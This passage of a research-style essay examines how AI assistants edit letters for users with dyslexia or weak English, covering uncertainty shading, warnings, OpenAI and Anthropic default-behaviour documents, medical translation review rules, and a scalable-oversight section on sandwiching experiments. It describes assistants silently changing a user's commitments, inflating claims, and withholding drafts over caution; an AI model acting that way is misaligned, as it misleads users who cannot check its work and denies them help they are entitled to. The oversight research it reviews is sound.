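The shading may have reassured people because of how the system calculated it. A word's uncertainty was 1 minus the probability the model gave it, and a fluent false sentence can consist largely of probable words. The probability also falls when several wordings would do equally well. In "I cannot pay on Friday", a model might give "cannot" a probability of 60%, because "can't" fits too, and "on" 97%. The shading would then draw the tenant's attention to "cannot", which is harmless, rather than to "on", which is wrong.

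The researchers did not calibrate the scores, which can be overconfident, so better scores might have helped more. The three displays also differed in how they looked and how the system calculated them, so it is hard to attribute the results to the level of detail alone. With shading, as with error highlights, the tenant would still have to read the words themselves.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

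A confident explanation can influence users more than a stated level of confidence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults hard factual questions along with answers from a fictional assistant. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

| Supplied with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
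|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The wrong answers attracted so much agreement because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it for wrong ones.

However, most of the 308 participants (189) never opened a source. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them. Some of that difference may be due to existing differences between the people who chose to open sources and those who did not.

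Explanations also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When the assistant gave a wrong answer on its own, participants said they would ask one 65.3% of the time. With an explanation, this fell to 27.6%. The tenant has more to lose from this than a fluent reader, because asking another question is one of the few checks she can easily make.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so other differences between the questions may have contributed to this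 gap.

These explanations were under 180 words, and Kim and colleagues expect the effect to weaken or vanish when contradictions are harder to find. They are likely to be harder to find for people who struggle to read, so an assistant should look for contradictions itself. If the tenant's edited letter said she could not pay on Friday and then promised a transfer on Friday morning, the assistant could ask her which was true.

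### What health warnings changed

In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether fuller warnings do more than the usual one-line disclaimer. They randomly assigned 500 American adults to see either the disclaimer alone or a series of cards, each describing one risk of using language models, with an example conversation. Some people got cards about risks in health, and others got cards about risks in general. In each group, some also got cards explaining how the models produce such faults. All participants then viewed the same five prewritten health conversations and answered questions about their attitudes.

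The cards lowered trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a little under half a standard deviation (d = −0.45). Cards about health lowered trust more than general ones, while the explanations of how models work made no significant difference. But the cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on AI. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, not a significant difference.

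The results depended on AI literacy, which the researchers scored from 0 to 2 using two quiz questions about language models. Among people who saw only the disclaimer, those who scored lowest trusted AI most and felt surest about when to use it. The cards lowered trust most in this low-scoring group, but only participants with higher scores became more confident about when to use AI. This analysis was exploratory and one of at least ten such tests, though the result for confidence (p = 0.001) would remain significant after correction for ten tests.

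The results call for caution because Zhou and colleagues measured how confident people felt, not whether they relied on the right answers. The more knowledgeable participants may therefore have gained confidence without gaining judgement. Every group saw some warning, so the study cannot show whether the usual disclaimer has any effect. Participants saw the cards only once, all could read English, and more than half had a degree. AI literacy is also different from reading ability, so a programmer with dyslexia might score full marks on the quiz and still miss a wrong date in a letter.

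Many participants wrote afterwards that people should verify important information, but they rarely said what they would verify or how. A user who cannot check is worse off, because a warning may lower her trust without giving her anything to do about it. She may give up a useful tool, or keep using it without trusting it, as the museum visitors did with their translations.

Users who cannot check an assistant's output can still decide which tasks to give it, if they have some idea of what could go wrong and how much it would matter. A warning is therefore likely to help them more before they start than after the output is finished. It is especially likely to help if it names the task, as in "Get advice before you answer an eviction notice", instead of giving general advice such as "check important information".

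### Knowing how the assistant works

If people with more knowledge get more out of warnings, it might help to teach users how an assistant works. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, tested this by shaping people's *mental models*, meaning their ideas of what a system does and how. They recruited 48 people with little understanding of AI writing tools. Half watched a four-minute video on using one, and the other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the tool generates suggestions. Each person then had up to 20 minutes to write a job application letter with the tool. Two of every five suggestions it made contained a planted spelling or grammar error.

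The second group's letters contained more errors per word (d = 0.67), although the researchers had expected fewer. These participants also accepted more of the faulty suggestions, even though they understood the tool better and found it easier to use. Ratings of the letters' relevance, flow and tone did not differ significantly between the groups.

Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the tool led people to trust it too much, but other explanations are possible. Only 42% of the second group were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the first. The researchers found no significant sign that this difference explained the accepted errors, but a study of 48 people could easily miss such an effect. The longer video may also have tired people, or they may have concentrated on the content of the suggestions and paid less attention to spelling.

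In interviews, every participant reported noticing errors in the suggestions. This awareness was evidently not enough to keep errors out of the letter, even for people who wrote English often and confidently. The tenant would probably gain more from learning which mistakes to expect, such as a date changed during a spelling fix, than from learning how a model predicts words. Rismani and colleagues did not test that kind of lesson.

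### Learning from mistakes nobody points out

People also learn how far to trust a system by seeing it succeed and fail. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied this in quiz tournaments where 23 experienced players teamed up with AI systems. The players knew the systems only by nicknames, and could mute one to stop it from answering on its own. A system's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team muted it, and eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have without it. On questions where the players saw AI suggestions before giving a final answer, their errors fell from 28% to 18% with practice.

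The systems' stated confidence was much less useful. When the players and an AI disagreed, choosing an answer by the AI's confidence did little better than chance. Even with good feedback, the players learned imperfectly, and 73% of their decisions to mute came later than ideal.

These players could see from the score whether an answer had been right. The tenant seldom finds out, and a simple calculation illustrates what that does to her trust. Suppose she starts by expecting one letter in ten to be wrong, and holds this belief as firmly as if she had already seen ten letters. After n more letters, in which she notices k wrong ones, a reasonable estimate of the error rate is

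(1 + k) ÷ (10 + n)

Suppose the assistant edits 50 letters and gets 5 wrong, a true error rate of 10%. A careful reader who notices 4 of the 5 errors estimates the rate at 8.3%. The tenant notices 1 and estimates 3.3%. If she noticed none, her estimate would be 1.7%. She counts every error she misses as a success, which raises her trust. To correct for this, she would need to know what share of errors she catches, and she cannot learn that from the errors she has noticed.

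*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* reports that 14% of surveyed users were unsure whether they had ever received false output from a language model. One of them had the model shorten or rearrange their own writing, which the researchers say the user considered relatively safe, although meaning drift occurs in this kind of task. Another participant, who had already had many texts summarised, lost trust after seeing the survey's example of an error. That person's trust had depended on not having seen a mistake, which is weak evidence that there were none.

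Users who cannot check the output need someone else to supply the missing feedback. A developer could test the assistant on many letters whose intended meaning is known and publish how often it changes a date, an amount or a commitment. Zhou and colleagues argue that nobody can give a reliable figure for the harm from general-purpose assistants, because people can ask them anything. Correcting letters is a narrower task, so a useful figure seems possible for it.

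### The case against warnings

A developer can add a disclaimer with almost no effort, but the tenant has to read it and work out what to do. The disclaimer may also shift the blame to her. Some of Zhou's participants blamed the faults in the examples on users who had shared too much or explained too little. If the assistant changes the day in her letter, she is not responsible for the mistake just because a disclaimer told her to check its work.

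Warnings can also cost users some of the benefit of good answers. In the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, a first-person hedge raised people's accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. If a system hedged every answer and was right a share a of the time, the overall change would be

8.4 × (1 − a) − 3.0 × a

This becomes negative when a is above about 0.74. At 95% accuracy, people would lose about 2.4 points if the assistant hedged everything. The threshold is rough because the figures come from an exploratory analysis of difficult questions. Still, as an assistant improves, a blanket hedge prevents fewer errors and casts doubt on more good answers.

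One reply is that a missed error can do more harm than a false alarm, as with flags on single edits. If accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much damage as rejecting a right one, the threshold rises from 74% to about 97%.

A system also need not hedge everything. Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random, and a system that hedged mainly when it was wrong would keep more of the benefit with fewer drawbacks. That depends on the model's confidence being informative, and it barely was when Gor's players disagreed with their AI teammates. Those teammates ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models may do better.

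The burden on the user is harder to address, because she still has to do the checking even if the warning is better worded. Zhou and colleagues cite a review of 127 papers which found that frightening messages work better when they include advice on how to respond. The tenant needs a response she can manage, such as listening to one sentence or taking the letter to her neighbour. If she has no such option, a warning can still help her decide whether to send the letter, and she may reasonably want to know the risk. But it will not identify the letters that are wrong, so she would benefit more from an assistant that changed fewer dates.

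## How the assistant should behave by default

The number of dates an assistant changes depends partly on how its developer wants it to behave when the user gives no detailed instructions. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document on this, and together the two documents cover most of the decisions in editing the tenant's letter.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that an assistant asked to translate, reformat or otherwise transform a text should leave alone everything the user did not ask it to change. In a conversation, it may tell the user that other changes are needed. OpenAI's example is a short program that probably contains a bug. The user asks only for type labels, so the assistant should add them, leave the bug in place and mention it underneath. In the tenant's case, the assistant should correct her spelling, keep "before Friday"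 and raise any other concern outside the letter.

OpenAI makes an exception when the output goes to other software, for instance when an app's developer has asked for "just the translation". The assistant should then follow the instruction without comment. Someone who clicks "fix my text" in such an app would get the text but not the note, unless the developer had arranged another way to show it.

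OpenAI forbids the assistant from misleading the user, including by withholding information that would materially change her understanding. The assistant should disclose any action that a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential. If there is a lot to report, it should summarise the main points and offer a fuller record on request. An assistant that knowingly changed the date and didn't tell her would break this rule. But it can't disclose a change of meaning that it hasn't noticed, so honesty alone does not protect her from most drift.

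OpenAI also wants the assistant to consider what users leave unsaid, such as a "not" they may have forgotten, and to lean towards asking before it does anything costly. Otherwise, the assistant should assume that people want roughly what an average reasonable person wants, and avoid trivial questions. That assumption suits the tenant badly because, unlike her, the average user can read the result. In one of OpenAI's examples of good behaviour, the assistant writes a poem with strict syllable counts and adds that the user "may want to double check". That advice helps a user who can count syllables, but it would be of little use to the tenant if it were about a letter.

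According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the October 2025 version added a section that discourages emotional reliance on the assistant, which is a different problem from relying on work one can't check. OpenAI revised the document in December 2025, mainly to add principles for teenagers, and again in August 2026, when it added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits.

*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic wrote mainly for its model Claude to read, relies more on judgement than on rules. The January 2026 text asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, to attend to people's unstated goals and standards, and to respect their right to make their own decisions. It treats reliance as healthy if the person would endorse it on reflection. By that test, the tenant's reliance on spelling correction is healthy because she wants a letter, not a spelling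 lesson. Her reliance on a letter that gives the wrong day is unhealthy because she would object if she knew about the error.

Anthropic also lists standards of good professional work for Claude, including staying within the scope of the request, being honest about what it did and didn't do, and working carefully even if nobody will check. The last standard comes close to addressing users like the tenant, but it requires diligence without explaining how to edit for them. OpenAI's rule on editing is more exact, but it doesn't distinguish users who can check the result from those who can't.

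Both companies admit that their models do not always behave as intended. Anthropic promises to report the discrepancies it finds, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as partly a target. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4o complied with it 72% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Those tests cover all kinds of behaviour, so they are a poor guide to how often a model oversteps when it edits a letter.

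### Three positions and three drafts

Someone who accepts all of this could still disagree about how much of the tenant's wording to keep. One position is that the assistant should edit as little as possible. The tenant can't review a rewrite, so the safest text is her own with the mistakes corrected. She chose those words and will recognise them if somebody reads the letter to her. But the letter may still sound like the work of someone who struggles to write, and the recipient may hold that against her.

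People who favour a full rewrite start from that weakness. The tenant wants others to judge her ideas, and spelling isn't the only thing that can make a writer look uneducated. Company directors have staff to draft their letters, and nobody expects them to use their own clumsy sentences. If the assistant helps the tenant less because she can't check its work, she gets worse service because she has difficulty reading. She may also say nothing if she expects to sound foolish, much as some Facebook users with dyslexia posted less after people criticised their writing.

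A third position is that the assistant should ask the user whether she wants a plain letter or a polished one and adapt to her answer, since only she knows. But a written question gives her more text to read, and some questions are hard to answer. "How formal should this be?" would not have helped the LaMPost participant who couldn't tell a professional sentence from a romantic one.

Three invented drafts show where each position works. The first is a complaint to a landlord:

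- **Draft:** "Your man come tuesday but he dint fix the boiler he just look at it. I told you 3 times now. I am not paying full rent untill it works."
- **Minimal edit:** "Your man came on Tuesday, but he didn't fix the boiler. He just looked at it. I have told you three times now. I am not paying full rent until it works."
- **Rewrite:** "Following Tuesday's inspection, the boiler remains faulty despite repeated requests. I will be withholding rent until the matter is resolved."

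The rewrite calls a quick look an inspection and drops the count of three. Worse, it makes the tenant appear to be refusing to pay any rent when she meant to pay part of it, which could put her at greater risk of eviction. The minimal edit is blunt, but the landlord will understand it, and that is enough for a complaint. The assistant could ask how much she plans to pay, since a figure would make the letter clearer, but the letter works without one.

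The second draft comes from a job application:

- **Draft:** "I help the manger with the rota and some times I done it my self when she was of."
- **Minimal edit:** "I helped the manager with the rota, and sometimes I did it myself when she was off."
- **Inflated rewrite:** "I managed staff scheduling and deputised for the manager in her absence."
- **Faithful rewrite:** "I helped the manager plan the rota and planned it on my own when she was away."

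The case for rewriting is much stronger here. Employers compare applicants partly by how they write, so plain but awkward sentences can lose her the interview. The faithful rewrite reads better than the minimal edit and keeps the same claims. The inflated rewrite implies that she did the manager's whole job, and she may discover this only when an interviewer asks about it. The passage has so few facts that the assistant could read them back to her in a few seconds.

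The third draft is a message to a clinic from a Spanish speaker with weak English: "I take the pill of the pressure two times and I am dizzy. Also I am constipated since Monday." The Spanish word *constipado* usually means that someone has a cold. A minimal edit would produce "I have been constipated since Monday", which is correct English but may be the wrong complaint. A rewrite would read more smoothly but have the same problem. "Two times" is also unclear, because she might take one tablet twice a day or have taken a double dose.

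The assistant can help with this message only by asking questions. It can ask in Spanish whether her nose is blocked or she can't go to the toilet, and how many tablets she took and when. She knows the answers, and they could change what the clinic tells her to do.

A reasonable default can combine the three positions, since none of them works for all three drafts. The assistant keeps the user's claims fixed, changes the wording as much as she asked, and asks a question when two readings would lead the recipient to act differently. If she writes "fix my spelling", it makes minimal edits. If she writes "make this sound professional", it writes new sentences that make the same claims. Supporters of minimal editing can fairly reply that models often change claims when they rewrite, even when told not to. Developers therefore have good reason to offer full rewrites only with a model that has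 been shown to preserve the user's claims.

### Guessing at a disability

The assistant could adapt sooner if it recognised from the draft that the user had dyslexia. Many people will never mention it, some because they have no diagnosis and others because they are tired of explaining themselves to every new service. If the assistant waits to be told, these users may go without help they would have welcomed.

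But misspellings are weak evidence of dyslexia. Suppose that 7% of users have it, and that 60% of them send heavily misspelt drafts, compared with 15% of everyone else. (The first figure is close to the estimate for children given earlier, and the other two are invented.) Of every 1,000 users, 42 with dyslexia and about 140 without it would send such drafts. An assistant that guessed "dyslexia" each time would be wrong more than three times in four. The other writers might be typing on a phone, in a hurry, or in their second language.

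The assistant learns little even from a correct guess that a user has dyslexia, because adults with dyslexia differ in what they find hard. A wrong guess could do lasting harm if the assistant stored it and treated the user differently from then on. Some older models did give worse answers to users whose biographies mentioned little schooling. OpenAI discourages this kind of guesswork in general. In one of its examples, a user in traditional dress asks over video for dinner recipes, and the assistant's mistake is to suggest food from the culture it infers. OpenAI also tells the assistant not to diagnose people.

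The assistant does not need to label the user as dyslexic, because it can respond to the draft itself. The questions and spoken checks described earlier are as useful to someone hurrying on a phone as to someone with dyslexia, so the assistant can offer them to everyone. If the tenant says she has dyslexia, the assistant should ask what helps her and remember the answer only if she wants it to.

Guessing a person's first language is easier to defend. Someone who writes her instructions in Spanish has shown that she knows Spanish, and a wrong guess is easy to correct. Without the guess, the assistant might not question "constipated", which she may have confused with "constipado", the Spanish word for having a cold. It should still check by asking about her nose, without questioning her English.

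One objection is that adjusting to the draft is also guessing, and a user can't object to an adjustment she doesn't know about. That is a reason to limit silent adjustments to extra checking, which does little harm if she didn't need it. If the assistant gave her shorter or simpler answers because she spells badly, she would lose information without knowing it.

### When care becomes condescension

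Needing help with a text is not demeaning in itself. A good interpreter helps a diplomat without simplifying her arguments or praising her for making them, and an assistant should help its users in the same way. If it writes a letter for a tenant who can't readily check it, it should read the date back to her so that she can decide whether the letter is right. But changing "furious" to "disappointed" because she might regret the stronger word would take a decision away from her.

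Too much explanation can also be condescending. OpenAI warns that users may find constant hedges and disclaimers condescending. Its defaults carry a similar risk, because they have the assistant assume that a user's long-term goals include learning and self-improvement. An adult with dyslexia who asks for a corrected letter may already have had years of spelling lessons. If the assistant adds an unrequested lesson on "until", it gives her more to read and treats her as a pupil.

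Deciding what to do is harder when the user seems to be making a mistake. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user who is quitting tomorrow wants a resignation letter. Earlier conversations show that the user is saving for a home, so the assistant mentions the conflict and suggests alternatives before drafting anything. OpenAI wants the assistant to raise such concerns briefly and then respect the user's decision.

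That approach may be fine for someone who could write the letter without help. But withholding the draft from the tenant could in effect stop her from sending a letter, since she may have no other way to produce one. The assistant should therefore give her the letter she asked for about the boiler and, at the same time, warn her that paying less than the full rent could put her home at risk, depending on the law where she lives. She can then send the letter, change it or get advice.

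### Who should do the checking

Even when a flag helps the tenant catch an error, it can seem unfair, because it gives her the job of checking the assistant's work, which she finds harder than almost anyone else does. The usual defence is that changing things without telling her would be worse, and that nobody else knows what she meant.

Both arguments are right, but about different things. Only she knows when her wages arrive, but the assistant is a better judge of whether "on Friday" means the same as "before Friday", so asking her about that would be unfair and unhelpful. It can avoid most such questions by not making optional changes, as the earlier flagging rule suggests. OpenAI's guidance on assistants that act for the user, such as by booking travel, gives another reason to limit questions. If they ask her to confirm every trivial step, she may learn to confirm everything automatically.

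The assistant still has a duty to tell her honestly if it has changed what the letter commits her to. Saying aloud, "This letter tells your landlord you will pay part of the rent," is probably enough.

### Instructions from someone who cannot see the result

Suppose the tenant asks for a professional letter and adds, "Don't ask me anything, I trust you." People give lawyers and translators similar instructions, and we usually think their consent is enough. An assistant that kept asking her questions would treat her as less entitled to delegate than a client who reads easily.

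However, she has agreed to a professional tone, not to a change in the letter's content, such as a refusal to pay any rent. A lawyer's client often can't check the work either, but can complain to a professional body or sue. Those safeguards make it more reasonable to delegate without checking, and the tenant has little comparable protection when an assistant alters her letter.

She should therefore decide the tone, the length and how often the assistant interrupts her, but she can't approve a change of fact that she doesn't know about. If she forbids questions, the assistant can keep her own wording wherever it is unsure and tell her in one sentence what the letter commits her to. This is consistent with OpenAI's system, in which hints can override some defaults, but only explicit instructions can override others, including truthfulness and the limit on unrequested edits. When she writes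 "Make it professional", she is explicitly asking for new wording but not for a change to her position on the rent.

She might also explicitly ask the assistant to change a claim, for example to make her sound more experienced. The assistant can present her real experience as favorably as possible, but OpenAI's rule against misleading people also covers third parties such as employers. The assistant should also tell her what each stronger sentence now claims, because she will have to answer questions about it at the interview.

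### When to send the user to a person

Sometimes a text matters so much that somebody qualified should check it. US health law has a detailed rule about this for patients with limited English. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the health reform of 2010, prohibits discrimination in many health programmes, including those that receive federal money. eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* gives the wording of the regulation. A hospital or other organisation that it covers may use machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review the result if any of these conditions holds:

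- The text is critical to the patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

The requirement was still in the federal code on 20 July 2026. The help must be free, accurate and timely, and protect the patient's privacy and her ability to make her own decisions. The National Health Law Program (2024) explains that the law also covers unintentional discrimination.

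The regulation also limits who may help. A hospital can't require patients to bring or pay for an interpreter. It may rely on a child only as a stopgap in an emergency, and on an unqualified adult only in the same circumstances or if the patient asks for that person in private with a qualified interpreter present. Staff who just describe themselves as bilingual don't count as qualified, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, a law firm's summary of guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). A neighbour who reads well enough to check the day in the tenant's letter may not know the word for a blood-pressure drug, and a patient may not want the neighbour to know that she takes one.

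There are reasonable objections to compulsory review. It costs money and takes time that a patient may not have. Someone who leaves hospital at two in the morning may get no written instructions in her language until the next day, or much later if the language is rare. If a hospital responds by translating less, some patients will go home with English instructions they can't read, which may be worse than an unreviewed translation. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for ‘Critical Text’*, a report on the original proposal, cited a 2021 study of Google Translate in emergency care, but translation software has improved considerably since that study.

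A rough calculation with invented numbers shows when these objections succeed. Suppose 2% of translated discharge instructions contain a harmful error, each such error causes a loss of 1,000, and a reviewer catches 90% of them. Review then prevents an average loss of 18 per document. It is worthwhile if the fee and the delay together amount to a loss of 5, but not if the patient has to wait two days, at a loss of 40. For an appointment reminder, where an error might cause a loss of only 20, review at the same rates would prevent a loss of 0.36 and would rarely be worthwhile.

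The three conditions already exclude most texts of that second kind. They don't account for the harm that waiting can cause, although the regulation separately requires help to be timely. Under the HHS letter, as McDermott Will & Emery summarise it, review should happen "as soon as practicable", which may leave room to hand over a translation first and correct it later. But the patient could take the wrong dose in the meantime. Interpreting by phone, which the regulation allows, is often a better stopgap because an interpreter could go through the instructions with the patient before she leaves. HHS counts both interpreters and translated materials as language assistance, so a hospital that holds back a written translation can still help the patient through an interpreter.

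Better software weakens the case for review but doesn't remove it. A lower error rate reduces the average harm, but the patient and a doctor who speaks only English are no more likely to notice the errors that remain.

The regulation does not apply to landlords or to an assistant that a patient uses at home, but its conditions are still a good guide to when an assistant should recommend a human translator. They cover an eviction notice because it affects someone's rights, a dose because it has to be accurate, and a tenancy agreement because it is full of technical language. A text about a missed parcel meets none of them, and sending the user to a translator would waste her time.

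A referral can also be a polite way of refusing. "Please consult a professional" is little help to a tenant who turned to an assistant because she had nobody else to ask. The assistant should do the task and also say whom to ask and about what. It could tell the dizzy patient, in Spanish, that she should call the clinic now if she may have taken a double dose, and that many US clinics must provide a free interpreter. The regulation lets her decline the interpreter if she prefers.

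If she sends the written message anyway, the assistant could offer to add a line in English saying that software helped write it and that she would like a call with an interpreter. Clinic staff would then know to check the word "constipated", which the patient cannot do herself.

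## Designing evaluations with these users

A sensible-sounding default can still let the tenant post a letter with the wrong day in it, so developers need to test their assistants with people like her. The test has to check whether the letters these people send match what they meant, which neither their satisfaction nor another model's rating can establish.

### What ratings and automatic scores miss

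The tenant's approval is weak evidence that a letter is sound, but her ratings are worth collecting for things only she can report, such as how tiring a check was or whether the letter sounds like her.

Developers often save money by having a language model do the rating. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 451 adults played airline and shop customers and then rated the AI agent that served them. Models rated the agent more generously than people did. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and its overall quality by 18%. A model that judges the tenant's letter also has no information about when her wages arrive. It can compare the letter with her draft, but the mistake may be in the draft.

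Readability formulas take even less effort to use. *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Dyslexia-Friendly Text Summarization Using GPT-4o* aimed for a score of at least 90 on Flesch Reading Ease, which depends only on words per sentence and syllables per word. "I cannot pay before Friday" scores 66 and "I cannot pay on Friday" scores 83, because "on" is one syllable shorter than "before". The paper recommends stopping after two rounds of refinement, because further rounds harm meaning more than they improve readability.

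### Sandwiching

Alignment researchers study a general version of this problem under the name *scalable oversight*, which means supervising an AI system that may be better at the task than its supervisors. One way to rehearse it is *sandwiching*, an experimental design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. It has three parties:

- **Non-experts** try to get reliable work from a model. They lack some skill or knowledge that the task needs, and they may not use any help from experts, including anything experts have already written.
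- **The model** is capable of doing the task well but does not do so reliably.
- **Experts** judge the result at the end.

This design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the non-experts who use it and that of the experts who judge the results. There may be no experts able to judge the most advanced future systems, so researchers use the experts available now to learn which methods of supervision work.

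*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first such experiment, in a simplified form. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. One group answered specialised exam questions, and the other answered questions about a story of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

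| Who answered | Exam questions right | Story questions right |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than people or the model alone. The model is now very old, and Bowman and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the design. Participants saw the right answer after every question, whereas the tenant never does. The results exclude two of the ten participants, who did so well unaided that they hardly counted as non-experts. Participants could also be confidently wrong. When the group vote on an exam question reached the highest possible confidence, it was right 81% of the time.

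A later experiment was less encouraging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. An AI model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly. People were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after questioning the model, significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by accepting all its answers. Reading the model's arguments for both answers made no overall difference to accuracy, though it seemed to help when the model was wrong. In a second experiment, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even the wrong ones.

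Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 data. Participants got exam questions right less often when they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. Perhaps they answered what they knew and otherwise accepted what the model told them. That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person catches none of the model's errors. But harder questions would also lead to longer conversations, so the reanalysis doesn't settle whether participants used it.

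More recent work has moved from quizzes to open-ended tasks. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) broke the planning of a website into small multiple-choice questions that a non-expert could answer, with "don't know" and "don't care" among the options. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the plans met 55% of the intended requirements, compared with 36% after an ordinary conversation. But in the main tests, one language model played the non-expert and another acted as judge. The requirements came from documents that the researchers had reconstructed from existing websites, not from participants who wanted those websites.

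Users with dyslexia or weak English suit this kind of experiment partly because they want the output, as the tenant wants her letter. Checking is already difficult for them, so researchers don't need to impose a five-minute timer. These users also know best what they meant, and skilled readers can establish what the text says. By comparing the two, a researcher can identify changes of meaning without finding one person who knows both.

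This advantage limits how far the results generalise. Recchia and colleagues think the participants in 2022 did well partly because they had knowledge the model lacked, and they expect that advantage to shrink as models improve. The tenant's advantage should last longer, because training can't give a model access to what she had in mind. A method that works for her letter may therefore fail on tasks where the user has no private knowledge, such as summarising her landlord's letter.

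### Building the evaluation

Suppose a developer wants to know whether the read-aloud comparison proposed earlier helps people with dyslexia catch changes of meaning. The developer should recruit by measured skill, because a diagnosis is a poor guide to how well an adult checks a letter. Each candidate could take a short reading test and look for a few planted errors in a practice text. Setting a cutoff beforehand avoids the need to drop people after seeing their results, which is what Bowman and colleagues did.

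Some common quality filters would harm these evaluations. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the tutorial took a median of 18 minutes, and the researchers excluded anyone who got more than three comprehension questions wrong. The same exclusion rule in a study of reading difficulty would remove the people the study is about. Researchers should give instructions aloud and recruit from places such as adult literacy classes as well as text-heavy online platforms.

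Before the assistant edits anything, the participant says aloud what she wants the letter to do. A researcher asks about dates, amounts, requests and refusals, and how firmly she means each, then reads the list back to her. The recording has to come first because she might otherwise adopt the assistant's wording as what she had meant all along. Zhou, Xi and colleagues scored their plans as the share of separate requirements met, and a letter can have a similar score:

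fidelity = intended claims kept ÷ intended claims recorded

A letter that keeps nine of a user's ten claims scores 90%, even if the missing claim is the day she can pay. The score also leaves out claims that the assistant added, such as that she has always paid on time. Researchers should therefore record how much each claim matters to the user and count added claims separately.

A participant's own letters are best for measuring how often real edits change the meaning. In tests with planted errors, everyone needs to see the same texts, so the researcher can describe a situation aloud and have each participant retell it. The participant then knows the intended meaning, although she has to remember a situation that isn't her own.

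Each planted error needs a known severity. Ki and colleagues used translations with errors graded minor or critical by their likely real-world effect. Their bilingual judges agreed only moderately on which translations were safe to share (0.449, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the researchers kept 20 high-agreement examples out of 40. This gives a clear answer key but leaves out doubtful cases. Xiao and colleagues got some of their errors by altering the Spanish source text, for instance by misspelling or deleting words, and seeing what went wrong in translation. Developers could similarly collect the real mistakes an assistant makes when it works on drafts by people with dyslexia.

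Most of the letters should be sound, because participants will check more carefully than they would at home if every second letter contains an error. One faulty letter in four is a workable compromise. The participant can then post the letter, change it or take it to somebody, as she normally could.

Ki and colleagues asked people for a decision before and after they saw the aid. This shows how each person's decisions change, but some of the improvement may come from looking twice. Researchers should therefore include a comparison group that looks twice without an aid. They should also time each decision, since an aid that doubles the checking time may not be worth using.

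Skilled readers then write down what each letter says about the day, the amount and so on, without knowing which aid the participant had. They should do this before they hear her recording, or they may read her intended meaning into the text. If they disagree about a letter, the landlord could misread it too, so researchers should mark it as ambiguous instead of taking a vote.

Finally, the evaluation should measure what follows from each decision. Somebody can play the landlord and say when he now expects the money, much as the choice of photograph in the museum separated misleading errors from harmless ones. Suppose that, of 20 letters, 5 contain a serious error. Posting one of those costs 50, and needlessly holding back a sound letter costs 5. (All these figures are invented.)

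| Policy | Bad letters caught | Sound letters held back | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post everything | 0 of 5 | 0 of 15 | 75% | 250 |
| Cautious aid | 4 of 5 | 4 of 15 | 75% | **70** |
| Relaxed aid | 2 of 5 | 1 of 15 | **80%** | 155 |

The cautious aid is no more accurate than posting everything, but it removes most of the harm. The relaxed aid is the most accurate and costs more than twice as much as the cautious one. Every evaluation should include the "post everything" row, because Recchia's results suggest that people can put a lot of effort into checking and still do worse than if they had accepted the output.

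### How many people to recruit

Suppose the developer expects people to judge 65% of letters correctly with one aid and 77% with another, about the gap Ki and colleagues found between error highlights and question-and-answer tables. A common target is 80% *power*, meaning that the study would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of independent judgements needed in each group is

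n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.65 and p₂ = 0.77, this gives about 220.

Twenty judgements from one person are not independent, because a careful reader tends to do well on all of them. If each person makes m judgements and the correlation between them is ρ, the total has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

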